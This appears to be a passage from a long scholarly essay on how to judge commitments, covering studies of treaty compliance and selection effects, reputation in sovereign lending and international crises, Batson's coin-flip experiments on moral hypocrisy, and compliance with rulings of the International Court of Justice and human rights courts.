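1. It estimates from measured characteristics how likely each state was to sign.
2. Some states signed although those characteristics made it unlikely, so something unmeasured presumably moved them.
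3. If these states also restricted payments less than their measured characteristics predict, the same hidden factor probably lies behind both.
4. The model subtracts the estimated influence of that factor before crediting anything to the treaty.

Among signers, she found a correlation of −0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1, between the hidden influences on signing and those on restricting payments. States with an unexplained tendency to sign were therefore less inclined to restrict payments. Among non-signers the correlation was −0.34, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. She estimated the treaty's effect at about 13 points, roughly half of what Simmons had found, and concluded that the legal commitment had little constraining power of its own.

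Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that doubts it can keep a promise has reason not to sign, so any serious commitment should be expected to screen. Governments that do sign may still face temptations they hadn't foreseen, and the promise then gives them an extra reason to comply. The distinction between screening and constraining matches the one between sinking costs and tying hands.

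They also disagreed about the four years before signing. Simmons and Hopkins think a government may remove its restrictions early to be sure it can keep the promise it is about to make. If so, the treaty deserves credit for the improvement, and Simmons's original estimate was too low. Von Stein had anticipated this reply. She argued that a government trying to build a good name would not behave best in the year of signing and then slip. She also argued that the hope of a good name can't explain why future signers were already different long before they signed. The second argument seems stronger, because the dip in restrictions in the year of signing may only reflect the IMF's reluctance to accept members that still had them.

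Simmons and Hopkins also raised technical objections. To separate selection from the treaty's effect convincingly, a model like von Stein's needs a variable that affects a state's restrictions only by affecting whether it signs. Hers included variables that appeared only in the signing equation, but she gave no reason to think that they met this condition. It also included a marker for every year after a state had signed, so every observation with that marker belonged to a signer. When a variable predicts the outcome perfectly, there is no correct value for the usual estimation method to find. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999%.

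Their most useful step was to break down the two estimates. Von Stein had changed several things besides the treatment of selection. The figures below are for the second year after a restriction.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simmons's type of model, rerun by Simmons and Hopkins | 26 points |
| The same, with the statistical form that von Stein used | 22 points |
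| Von Stein's full model, with the correction for selection switched off | 16 points |
| Von Stein's full model | 13 points |

On these figures, selection accounts for only 3 or 4 of the 13 points between the top and bottom rows. Most of the rest comes from other choices, mainly how each model allows for the time since a state last restricted payments. But the bottom row comes from the estimator that Simmons and Hopkins consider faulty, so they can't rely much on the 3 or 4 points either.

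They preferred *matching*, which compares signers with non-signers that resemble them in measured ways and drops states that have no close counterpart. It gave effects close to Simmons's original ones. In one matched set, the share of signers restricting payments fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before signing, so the steep fall that von Stein found came largely from states without a close match. Matching makes the results depend less on the choice of model, but it doesn't correct for unmeasured differences, which were von Stein's main concern.

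Von Stein showed that signers differed from non-signers before they signed, but Simmons and Hopkins showed that her correction for this was unreliable. Even in their rerun of her model, acceptance reduces restrictions by about 10 points in the first year after a restriction, with a margin of error that excludes zero. In the second year the margin runs from −3.5 to 28.5 points, which includes both zero and Simmons's 27. From the third year on, the estimates are about 1 point and can't be distinguished from zero. Article VIII therefore probably changed some conduct, mostly among governments that had recently given up restrictions, but nobody has established by how much.

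### When the comparison hides an effect

Researchers can also control for too many factors. Benjamin Valentino and colleagues studied international wars from 1900 to 2003 and found that the number of civilians an army killed on purpose depended on its strategy, not on whether its government had ratified the treaties on the conduct of war. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, points out that the treaties may have influenced the strategy. If governments that ratify them are less willing to starve a city by siege, comparing only armies that used the same strategy would hide that benefit.

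Some researchers use a sharper test, which is whether governments keep a commitment when they are later pressed to break it. Between 2002 and 2006, the United States pressed other governments to promise never to hand over Americans to the International Criminal Court, sometimes threatening to withdraw military aid. For members of the court, this promise conflicted with the treaty they had already joined. Judith Kelley found that members with a strong commitment to the rule of law tended to refuse. Of the four countries she studied closely, Australia, Costa Rica and Estonia refused, chiefly citing their earlier obligation, while Botswana gave in. Selection still matters here, since supporters of the court were more likely to join it. But the American demand gave members a reason to abandon their commitment, which helps to separate those that were bound by it from those it had never inconvenienced.

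### Human rights treaties

A government that breaks a trade treaty can expect its partners to retaliate. Human rights treaties lack this major reason for compliance, because other governments won't respond to a government's torture of its citizens by torturing their own. Chayes and Chayes themselves accept that governments sometimes sign these treaties to appease an audience, with little intention of carrying them out.

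Early statistical work was discouraging. Oona Hathaway reported in 2002 that countries that had ratified human rights treaties often treated people no better than countries that hadn't, and sometimes worse. She suggested that governments can ratify instead of reforming, because ratification earns them praise and monitoring is weak. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in 2005 and called it a paradox of empty promises. They found that ratification alone did not improve conduct, but that governments behaved better where their countries had closer links to international human rights groups. Such groups could quote a government's promises back at it, much as candidates for European Union membership did in Schimmelfennig's account of rhetorical entrapment.

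Signing a treaty may not be the reason that signers have a worse record than other states. According to Washington Monthly, an American magazine, Yonatan Lupu argued that selection probably explains the difference. He estimated states' preferences by adapting a method that political scientists use to place members of Congress on a political scale. Researchers could then allow for those preferences when comparing states that had signed a treaty with those that hadn't.

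In her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons found that ratifying a treaty improved conduct where organised groups wanted to hold the government to the treaty and independent courts could hear their cases. The effect was clearest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor secure dictatorships. In a stable democracy most of the rights already exist, and in a secure dictatorship few people can safely demand them.

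An average over all countries can hide a treaty's effect in some of them. In an invented example, a treaty raises a human rights score by 10 points in 40 countries where people can use it in court and has no effect in 60 others. The average effect is 4 points, which a study could easily miss in noisy data. Treating that average as the effect of signing would overstate the effect in the 60 countries and understate it in the 40.

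### Stricter monitors

These studies mostly relied on scores that researchers derived from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. In 2014 Christopher Fariss argued that the reports had become stricter as monitors gained better access to information, looked harder and counted more kinds of mistreatment as abuse. A government could therefore improve its conduct and still receive the same score or a lower one.

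Suppose a country's police tortured 100 prisoners in 1985 and 60 in 2010, but monitors learned of 40 cases in the first year and 50 in the second. Torture would have fallen by 40% while reported cases rose by a quarter. If the country ratified a treaty against torture between those dates, then judging by the reports, its conduct would seem to have worsened after it signed. The same thing can happen across many countries, because more of them had ratified by the later years, when monitors were strictest.

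Fariss combined scores based on the annual reports with records of mass killings and other extreme violence. He thought these records were less sensitive to changing standards, partly because researchers had revised them as new evidence came to light. He then let the standard behind the annual reports vary from year to year while holding the standard for the extreme events constant. On this measure, respect for human rights had improved since about the 1980s. Using it also changed the association between ratifying the UN Convention against Torture and a government's conduct from negative to positive.

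David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement Fariss found depends on the records of mass killing. Governments may have stopped massacring people without becoming any less likely to beat prisoners. If so, Fariss's method would make a fall in massacres look like a general improvement. Fariss defended his conclusion, but it depends most on the assumption that both kinds of abuse reflect the same underlying conduct.

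Fariss's argument nonetheless weakens the claim that ratification makes governments behave worse, because stricter reporting could produce the same pattern. The argument doesn't show that the treaties caused an improvement, since the governments that ratified may have been improving already. Researchers could check the standards directly by removing the dates from old and new case files and having the same people score them all under one set of rules, but this would cover only abuses recorded at the time.

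## What past conduct reveals about the party

Research on treaties mostly estimates the average effect of a commitment across many governments, but a buyer deciding whether to trust one firm often has only that firm's record. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each entry in the record should count.

### Easy promises and costly ones

Suppose the firm is either reliable or opportunistic, and the buyer thinks the two equally likely. (All the numbers here are invented.) When keeping a promise requires no sacrifice, both types keep it 95% of the time and break it only by accident. When it does require a sacrifice, the reliable type still keeps it 95% of the time, but the opportunist does so only 20% of the time.

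The theorem is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that the firm is reliable, after the evidence = odds before × (chance of that evidence from a reliable firm ÷ chance of it from an opportunist).

| What the firm did | Multiply the odds by | Probability that it is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Kept ten easy promises | 1 | 50% |
| Kept one costly promise | 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 | 83% |
| Kept two costly promises | 4.75 × 4.75 = 22.6 | 96% |
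| Broke one costly promise | 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 1/16 | 6% |
| Kept two costly promises and broke one | 22.6 ÷ 16 = 1.4 | 59% |

If a party is initially as likely to be committed as not, it still is after keeping ten easy promises, or a thousand, because both types keep easy promises equally often. If a firm has never been tempted to break a promise, even a long record doesn't show which type it is.

One breach outweighs one kept promise because a reliable firm rarely breaks its word. The weight of a breach therefore depends on how often reliable firms fail by accident. If unruly distributors meant that a reliable firm kept only 80% of its promises when doing so was costly, a single breach would leave a 20% chance that the firm was reliable, not 6%. So the reason for a breach matters a good deal when judging the firm.

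Outsiders often can't tell whether a promise was costly to keep. If the buyer thinks there is an even chance that it was, an opportunist would have kept it 57.5% of the time, and seeing the firm keep it raises the buyer's estimate that the firm is reliable to only 62%. The buyer's initial estimate also matters, since a buyer who began by thinking that only one firm in ten was reliable would reach just 35% after seeing one costly promise kept.

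The third row also depends on the two occasions being separate tests. If the firm waited both times because the same insurer insisted on it that month, the buyer has learned little from the second occasion beyond what the first showed.

### How lenders judge a government's repayments

People who lend to governments risk their own money on this inference, and they can seldom seize much if a government stops paying. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz studied how lenders have made it over three centuries. *Debt Default and History*, a review of the book, describes the three reputations a borrower can have in his theory. *Stalwarts* always pay. *Fair-weathers* pay in good times but not always in bad ones. *Lemons* don't pay in bad times and sometimes also default in good ones.

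With three types, a repayment can mean different things depending on when it happens. Suppose the three types are equally common (all the numbers here are invented). In good times, stalwarts and fair-weathers repay 98% of the time and lemons 70%. In bad times, stalwarts repay 95% of the time, fair-weathers 45% and lemons 10%.

| What the borrower did | Stalwart | Fair-weather | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
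| Paid in good times | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Paid in bad times | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Defaulted in bad times | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| Defaulted in good times | 6% | 6% | 88% |

Lenders barely change their opinion of a borrower that pays in good times, but a payment in a slump nearly doubles the probability that the borrower is a stalwart. A default in a boom leaves little doubt that the borrower is a lemon, whereas a default in a slump could come from a fair-weather or a lemon. In Tomz's theory, a government's reputation changes when it does something investors didn't expect, so a country that everyone already regards as a fair-weather should lose little by defaulting in a depression.

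Interest rates suggest that lenders distinguished between records. In Tomz's data for 30 governments in 1872, lenders charged about 5.5% to countries with a good record, more than 8% to first-time borrowers and countries with older defaults, and more than 25% to recent defaulters. The gaps remained after he controlled for each country's debt and exports. Lenders apparently treated first-time borrowers much like countries with older defaults, which was harsh but makes sense if they couldn't tell which new borrowers were reliable.

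If these higher rates were a punishment, they would be weaker evidence of what lenders had inferred, but they should also have made lending to past defaulters unusually profitable. Peter Lindert and Peter Morton looked at what investors earned on government debt between 1850 and 1983 and found no sign of higher returns. The extra interest seems to have roughly covered the extra defaults, as it would if lenders were simply estimating the risk.

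More recent evidence suggests that lenders consider the circumstances of a default. Dias, Richmond and Wang reported in 2012 that half of defaulting countries had not regained normal access to credit seven years after the default ended. When the default followed a natural disaster, half regained it within three years. Lenders may have seen that a default after an earthquake is weak evidence of a government's unwillingness to pay, though countries may also recover faster from earthquakes than from whatever causes most defaults. Eberhardt, in *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, compared explanations of default across developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015. Reputation and the effects of events in other countries mattered most, and the evidence for punishment was less convincing.

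### Patterns that no single act would show

A party can also follow a fair procedure to the letter while making sure that it wins. The firm whose laboratory passes every product does this, and an outsider can't detect it from a single certificate. The psychologist Daniel Batson devised an experiment in which the manipulation showed up only when the researchers added up the results.

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. Each woman had to divide two tasks, one with rewards and one dull, between herself and another participant. She didn't know that the other participant was fictitious. When the researchers didn't mention morality, 16 of 20 women gave themselves the task with rewards.

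In another version, the women could flip a coin to decide. Ten of the 20 did so. Nine of those ten ended up with the better task, as did nine of the ten who simply chose.

Each of those nine could say that chance had favoured her, and some were certainly telling the truth. But if all ten had followed a fair coin, nine or more would have won only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). If ten more women had produced the same result, making 18 favourable flips out of 20, the chance of doing at least that well honestly would have been about one in 5,000.

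The total also gives a rough estimate of how many cheated. About five of the ten should have lost the toss, but only one gave away the better task, so perhaps four of the five losers ignored the coin. Each of the nine who kept the better task still had about a five in nine chance of having won it fairly. The experiment therefore shows that some people in the group cheated, but not which ones.

People who flipped the coin rated their own conduct as more moral than did people who openly took the better task. Two further studies by Batson's group in 2002 found no support for the idea that this difference came from people who had won the flip honestly.

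What they were thinking is less clear. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), the same group gave people a coin with clearly labelled sides, so that nobody could misread the result, and the assignments were still unfair. When participants who flipped the coin sat in front of a mirror, half took the better task, as expected with a fair coin. The researchers thought that the mirror made people compare their behaviour with their own standards. But the groups were small, so a result of exactly half is compatible with considerable cheating. When the researchers had not reminded participants of moral standards beforehand, self-awareness led participants to adjust their standards to suit their behaviour.

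Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, concluded that the experiments gave little evidence that people want to be moral and much evidence that they want to appear moral. Later studies, reported in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, found that people let a coin decide their payoffs only if they could fudge the outcome. That suggests they knew what they were doing, but the pattern in the totals undermines their claim of fairness just as much if they deceived themselves.

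The same method can expose a firm that exploits judgement calls. Suppose a firm has to decide 20 times whether a change to a product is large enough to need a new test. It says it decides each case on its merits, and it skips the test 18 times. If an honest firm would skip the test about half the time, this record is as suspicious as the coin. But if 80% of the changes were trivial, about one honest firm in five would skip the test at least 18 times.

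Everyone knows how often a fair coin lands heads, but someone has to find out how often an honest firm would decide in its own favor, for example by asking engineers who don't know which answer suits the firm to decide the same 20 cases. Investigators who search many records for a suspicious one also need a stricter standard, because among 5,000 honest people who each flip a coin 20 times, about one will win at least 18 times.

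### When an opportunist behaves well on purpose

The opportunist in the first table breaks most costly promises as they come up. A cleverer one, knowing that buyers are watching, would keep its promises until breaking one brought a large gain. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed how far an opportunist can go in imitating a reliable party.

The economist Reinhard Selten posed a puzzle about a chain store that faces a series of rivals, each deciding whether to open a competing shop. If a rival opens one, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. A store that everyone knows to be rational never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals might seem a good way to frighten off the rest. It has no reason to fight the last rival, because nobody is left to frighten. The last rival therefore enters whatever happened before,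 so fighting the second-to-last achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first.

In Kreps and Wilson's version, the rivals think there is a small chance that this store enjoys price wars, and every rival can see how the store treated earlier rivals. In their worked example, that chance is 10%, and a rival gains as much from sharing the market as it would lose in a price war.

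1. With five or more rivals still to come, an ordinary store would fight anyone who entered. Giving in once would show that it was ordinary, and all the later rivals would then enter.
2. A store that enjoys fighting would do the same. A price war at this stage therefore tells the rivals nothing, and they still put the chance that it likes fighting at 10%.
3. The rivals expect a fight from either kind of store, so they stay out.
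4. When only three rivals remain, an ordinary store would fight just one time in three. The next rival therefore takes the risk and enters. If the store fights, the probability that it likes fighting rises to 25%.
5. The ordinary store gives in to the last rival, if it has not done so already.

Even if the rivals thought there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store liked fighting, they would stay out as long as more than ten rounds remained. The store could fight in dozens of early rounds without giving them any evidence of its type, because they learn from its conduct only near the end, when an ordinary store might give in.

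Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that their model makes the store's reputation unusually valuable, because a single lapse destroys it completely. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by cleverly choosing the rivals' initial doubts. So the model shows that long imitation can be rational, but not how common it is.

Models closer to ordinary promises show similar risks. In a 1985 paper by Joel Sobel, a party can build a good reputation when little is at stake and exploit it when more is. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018) models a government that may or may not be able to default. A government that can default borrows just as one that can't would, and lenders find out which kind they have lent to only when it stops paying.

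Adding an imitator to the invented illustration, with all three types equally likely, shows how this affects the buyer's inference. The imitator keeps 95% of both easy promises and ordinary costly ones. When the stakes are highest, it keeps only 20%, while the reliable type still keeps 95%.

| What the firm did | Reliable | Imitator | Simple opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept one ordinary costly promise | 45% | 45% | 10% |
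| Kept five ordinary costly promises | 50% | 50% | almost 0 |
| Also kept one at the highest stakes | 83% | 17% | almost 0 |

Keeping costly promises quickly rules out that a firm is a simple opportunist, but it can't show whether the firm is reliable or an imitator. If reliable firms and imitators are equally common, the probability that the firm is reliable can't rise above 50%, however many ordinary promises it keeps. If reliable firms outnumbered imitators by ten to one, the limit would be about 91%.

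Telling a reliable firm from an imitator matters only to someone who will depend on the firm when it has most to gain from a breach. That person should look at how the firm acted when a breach would have paid unusually well, or when it thought nobody would find out. Its conduct shortly before a bankruptcy or a planned exit from the market is also revealing, since a firm with no future has no reputation to protect.

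### Whether a record earned in one place counts in another

Buyers may not draw these inferences, and political scientists have argued over whether governments do. The dispute is mainly about a reputation for *resolve*, or willingness to risk war. Resolve differs from honesty, but both allies and enemies have to judge whether a state will act on its word when doing so is dangerous.

Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that states do not get a reputation for weakness among their adversaries. He thought that when an opponent backs down, leaders attribute it to the circumstances rather than the opponent's character, so they don't expect it to back down next time. He did think that a state could earn a reputation for resolve by standing firm. Daryl Press studied how leaders assessed their opponents in the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers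 based their predictions on whether an opponent had backed down before. They looked at the opponent's military power and how much it had at stake.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that past conduct helps leaders judge what an opponent has at stake. If a government gives up a territory without fighting, others may conclude that it cares little about such places. They may later mention only this weak interest, and not the episode they inferred it from.

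Historians may also look at the wrong moment. During a crisis, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements, because they have already absorbed the old record. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force. A historian who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct evidence of this reasoning.

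Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which states get challenged in the first place, using 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and they let the effect of backing down fade over ten years.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Backed down last year, against not in the past ten years | More than twice as likely to face a new challenge |
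| The same, leaving out challenges from the state it had yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Backed down over territory last year, against not in the past ten years | More than 15 times as likely to face a new challenge over territory |
| No military victory in the past ten years, against a victory last year | 50% more likely to face a challenge |

The first result holds after accounting for military power, distance, alliances and how often the state had been in disputes. It also holds when each pair of states is compared only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries but not recent ones. For example, a government that is losing control of its army may back down this year and attract a challenge next year for the same reason, even if nobody has learned anything from its retreat. A military victory is also hard to interpret, because it can show strength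 as well as resolve.

Still, the critics now have to explain why retreats so often precede challenges, including from states that had only watched the retreats. One critic, replying on War on the Rocks, accepts that a state's record probably influences its adversaries but rejects the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

The results on territory support that narrower objection. Backing down over something other than territory had a much smaller effect on later challenges over territory, and the estimate fell just short of statistical significance.

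Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, had already given a reason to expect such limits. They argue that a state has several reputations, because keeping different agreements costs it different amounts at different times. A breach of one agreement should make others doubt a second agreement only if two conditions hold:

- the same kind of event makes both agreements expensive to keep;
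- the state values the second agreement no more than the one it broke.

If the firm breaks its testing promise when laboratory fees triple, its customers should doubt its other promises that depend on those fees. They have less reason to doubt that it will pay its largest supplier, which it can't do without.

Downs and Jones note that the United States fell behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation based their plans on its payment record with their own organisation. European and American governments fought together against Yugoslavia during a trade dispute over bananas. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American policymaker said the country's credibility had suffered. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone in Germany worried about American protection as a result, because everyone knew that the United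 States valued Germany more than Haiti.

A state's concern for its reputation protects its large allies more than its small ones, which need the protection more. If the state betrays a small ally, its larger allies can assume that it values them more, so its reputation suffers little. But if it betrays a large ally, all its other allies have reason to worry.

Some researchers doubt that reputations stay so separate. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, argue that if a country can save money safely whatever its past conduct, it may not repay just to protect its reputation with bankers. But the country also depends on trust in many other relationships, and the risk that a default would damage those too could give it enough reason to pay. Few researchers have tested whether defaults do damage those other relationships.

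Sanctions don't necessarily show distrust. A government that restricts trade with a country over its human rights record may be trying to force a change of policy, without expecting the country to cheat on trade. To tell the two motives apart, Downs and Jones suggest looking at which cooperation other states cut. States that feared another breach would cut cooperation where a breach would hurt them most, while states that wanted to punish would cut whatever hurt the offender most.

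### When the leadership changes

A record may also lose value when different people take charge. In the two-type illustration, a firm that has kept two costly promises has a 96% chance of being reliable. Suppose it appoints a new chief executive who has a 30% chance of changing how it treats its promises, and that if she does, the firm is equally likely to become either type. Her appointment alone lowers the probability that the firm is reliable to 82% (0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 50%).

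How much to discount a past record when someone new takes over depends on how much power that person has. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth argue that reputations attach most to whoever has the most influence over the decision. In their survey experiments, people drew stronger conclusions from a country's past conduct than from a particular leader's, but the leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence. A testing promise that the founder enforces personally should therefore lose more credibility when she leaves than one written into contracts with retailers.

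Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether other states treat a country that has backed down differently once it has a new leader. They compared countries where the leader who backed down was still in office with countries where that leader had left, and could not distinguish the effects on later challenges. Potential challengers did not seem to forget a retreat when the leader responsible left office. But the data cover only how other states treated the successor, not whether the successor was more or less likely to back down.

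A wholly new regime has few separate reputations. Other states will tend to test it with modest agreements before they risk important ones, as Downs and Jones expect, and this gives it an unusually strong reason to keep the modest ones. Early good conduct from a new regime is therefore weaker evidence than the same conduct from an old one, since a regime that meant to exploit its good name later would also keep its early agreements.

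## Compliance with the rulings of international courts

In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, nobody had the authority to say whether the American promise to "act" meant sending missiles or going to war. When a court rules on a dispute, it decides what the parties owe each other, so compliance with its ruling should be easier to see.

### What a ruling adds to a promise

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides legal disputes between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. In 1994 Cameroon asked it to settle who owned the Bakassi Peninsula, on the coast where Cameroon meets Nigeria. Until the Court ruled, both governments could claim to respect the border because they disagreed about where it ran. In October 2002 the Court placed Bakassi in Cameroon and told Nigeria to withdraw its soldiers, police and officials "expeditiously and without condition". Members of the United Nations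 undertake to comply with the Court's decisions in their own cases, so both states now had to accept the same border, and Nigeria had to leave Bakassi.

The Bakassi ruling set no deadline, but some orders make it clear exactly when a state breaches them. In March 1999 the ICJ ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, from being executed before the Court decided Germany's case. Arizona executed him later on the day of the order. Simmons points out that precise obligations make it harder for a state to plausibly deny breaking them.

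The Court can't punish a state that ignores it. *Adjudicating in anarchy*, a 2004 article by Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, argues that a ruling can still change what states do because each side learns from it what to expect of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states claim territory worth 10. If both stand firm, they fight a war that does 8 worth of damage to each. Each has an even chance of winning the territory, so each can expect 5 − 8 = −3.

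| | B stands firm | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | −3, −3 | 10, 0 |
| A gives way | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

Each state wants to stand firm if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will stand firm. If a court awards the territory to A, both expect A to stand firm, so B does better by giving way and getting 0 than by fighting. B has then honoured the ruling, under the counterfactual definition, even if it doesn't care about the law. But if the territory is worth 20, fighting brings each side 10 − 8 = 2, which is more than the 0 B gets by giving way. The ruling then changes nothing, so we should expect courts to have the most trouble with the disputes that matter most to the loser.

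### What a ruling leaves open

International courts often say what a state must achieve and let it choose the means. In *Avena* (2004), the ICJ found that American officials had failed to tell Mexican prisoners on death row that they could contact their consulate, and it ordered judicial review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to carry this out, but the Supreme Court held in 2008 that he couldn't do so without a law from Congress. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. The president had tried to comply but lacked the power, whereas the United States as a whole could have complied, since Congress could have passed the law.

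A ruling can also be nearly as vague as the treaty behind it. In 1977 Hungary agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube with Czechoslovakia, but it later abandoned the project. In 1997 the ICJ held that the treaty was still in force and told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith over how to carry it out. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, reports that Slovakia then insisted on the treaty, while Hungary maintained that it didn't have to build a dam. Years of talks achieved little. Constanze Schulte, who wrote a book on the Court's record, thought it wrong to speak of non-compliance while the two sides were still negotiating, but on that view it is hard to say when either could have been in breach.

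If the loser refuses to comply, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Council has never enforced one. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a proposal. In 1986, when Nicaragua sought the Council's support for a judgment against the United States, the United States used its veto.

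### Why estimates of the Court's record differ

Schulte's 2004 book covered 27 cases in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had reached a judgment on the merits by the end of 2003. She called the record of compliance generally satisfactory and found open, wilful disregard in only four cases. Paulson (2004) was a little less positive in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*. In 2005, Eric Posner and John Yoo, who were more sceptical of permanent courts, calculated compliance rates from Ginsburg and McAdams's list of cases. Joan Donoghue, then a judge at the Court, suggested in 2014 that states had complied with perhaps three-quarters of its judgments, depending on how one classified them.

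| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte | Judgments on the merits, 1946–2003 | Generally satisfactory |
| Ginsburg and McAdams's cases, as Posner and Yoo used them | 39 disputes with a recorded outcome, 1947–2003 | 64% |
| Paulson | Decisions from 1946 to 1987, then to 2004 | Full compliance with 80%, then 60% |
| Llamzon | Final judgments after 1986 | Substantial compliance with almost all |
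| Donoghue | Judgments up to 2014 | Perhaps three-quarters |

The 64% rate pools all 39 disputes. Posner and Yoo reported 61.9%, which is the average of the separate rates for three kinds of jurisdiction. Another 53 disputes on the list had no compliance outcome that they could count. Missing outcomes can greatly change a compliance rate. A. M. Stuyt's survey of arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 recorded compliance in 206 of 220 cases, or 94%, but gave no information on 247 others. If the losing states ignored all of those awards, the overall rate was 44%.

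Scholars also disagree about what counts as compliance. For Llamzon, it is enough that a judgment reduces tension and resolves the source of the dispute, whatever the losing state says about it at home. Paulson's percentages count only full compliance. In 1994 the ICJ awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a desert region that Libya had occupied since 1973, and Libya's troops left within four months, monitored by UN observers. Schulte considered this exemplary, but Paulson listed the judgment among the five with the least compliance, because of later reports that Libyans were still in the strip and that Libya supported rebels there.

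Whether a state is counted as complying also depends on when its record is assessed. Albania refused for decades to pay Britain the damages that the Court awarded in 1949, after mines in the Corfu Channel damaged British warships. The two countries settled in the 1990s, so a researcher who recorded a breach in 1980 would have recorded a very late payment in 2000.

Some studies leave out whole classes of cases. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) covers only disputes over land, rivers and seas, including cases from the ICJ's predecessor. *Why Comply?* (Jones, 2012) excludes twelve cases that had no judgment on the merits. Most of the studies focus on final judgments and omit provisional measures, the temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until the Court decides. Matei Alexianu estimated in 2023 that states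 comply with only about half of these orders. Until 2001, when the Court declared them binding in its LaGrand judgment, a state could argue that it had no duty to obey them.

Garay and colleagues conclude that compliance has declined, though they offer no new percentage. Their main recent examples are provisional orders against Myanmar over the Rohingya, Russia over Ukraine and Israel over Gaza, which they say the three governments have largely ignored. These cases don't show that states respect the Court less than they used to, because the mix of cases has also changed. The Court issued ten provisional measures in its first fifty years and eight in the year to July 2024, and many of the recent ones concern wars. If states obeyed 80% of rulings on borders and 20% of orders to stop fighting, compliance with a court that moved from hearing only border cases to an equal mix would fall from 80%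 to 50%, even if no state changed its behaviour.

### Which disputes reach the Court

A state can consent to the Court's jurisdiction in several ways. Two governments can agree to submit a particular dispute, or sign a treaty that lets either sue over disputes arising from it. A state can also accept the Court's "compulsory" jurisdiction in advance, which allows other states that have done the same to sue it. Only 74 states have accepted it, many with broad exceptions. The figures that Posner and Yoo used suggest that compliance is more common when governments consent to a particular case.

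| How the Court got the case | Complied | Did not comply | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to submit that dispute | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Clause in a treaty | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 6 | 40% |

This could be a selection effect, since governments that agree to send a particular dispute to court have probably decided they can accept losing. The Japanese judge Shigeru Oda argued similarly in 2000, warning that states taken to court against their will would ignore the result. Llamzon disagrees. Three of the five judgments on Paulson's list came from special agreements, including those on the Danube dams and the Aouzou Strip. Nigeria had objected to the Court's jurisdiction over Bakassi but eventually complied.

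Neither side has much evidence. A list of troublesome cases can't give a compliance rate for each route, because it leaves out the cases that went smoothly. The rates in the table rest on so few disputes that changing two verdicts would raise the 40% rate to 60%. Even if the route to court turned out not to matter, governments would still keep their most sensitive disputes out of court where they could, so we can learn little from the record about how they would treat rulings on those disputes.

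### Paying compensation and avoiding reform

Human rights courts often order a government to do several things at once. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights may tell it to compensate a victim's family, apologise, prosecute the killers and change the law that protected them. Darren Hawkins and Wade Jacoby compared this court with the European Court of Human Rights in 2010 and found that partial compliance was common. Governments tended to pay compensation but avoid prosecutions and wider reform.

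A government that pays and apologises but does nothing else can have complied with half of the orders against it but fully with none of the judgments. Either figure alone could be misleading. Payment is often the easiest order to carry out, and it gives the government something to cite when critics complain. A record made up mostly of payments is therefore weak evidence that the government would carry out a harder order.

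Still, leaders' unwillingness is only one explanation for a failure to prosecute. A finance ministry can pay compensation on its own, but a prosecution needs prosecutors and judges, whom a president may have no right to command. *Courts Resisting Courts* reports that national courts shirk the Inter-American Court's rulings more than any other branch of government. Elected leaders may also hesitate to prosecute soldiers when voters trust the army and would rather not have its past investigated. Knowing whether a government at least introduced the necessary bills and funded the investigations would help in judging its commitment, because those steps are within its power.

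A government can also wait until its critics will accept a small change. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners was unlawful. Parliament kept the ban, and in 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to support it. In 2017 the government proposed administrative changes that would let a small number of prisoners vote, such as some on temporary release. The European committee that supervises these judgments closed the case the following year. Britain is now recorded as having complied, though most convicted prisoners still can't vote.

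### Japan and the whaling judgment

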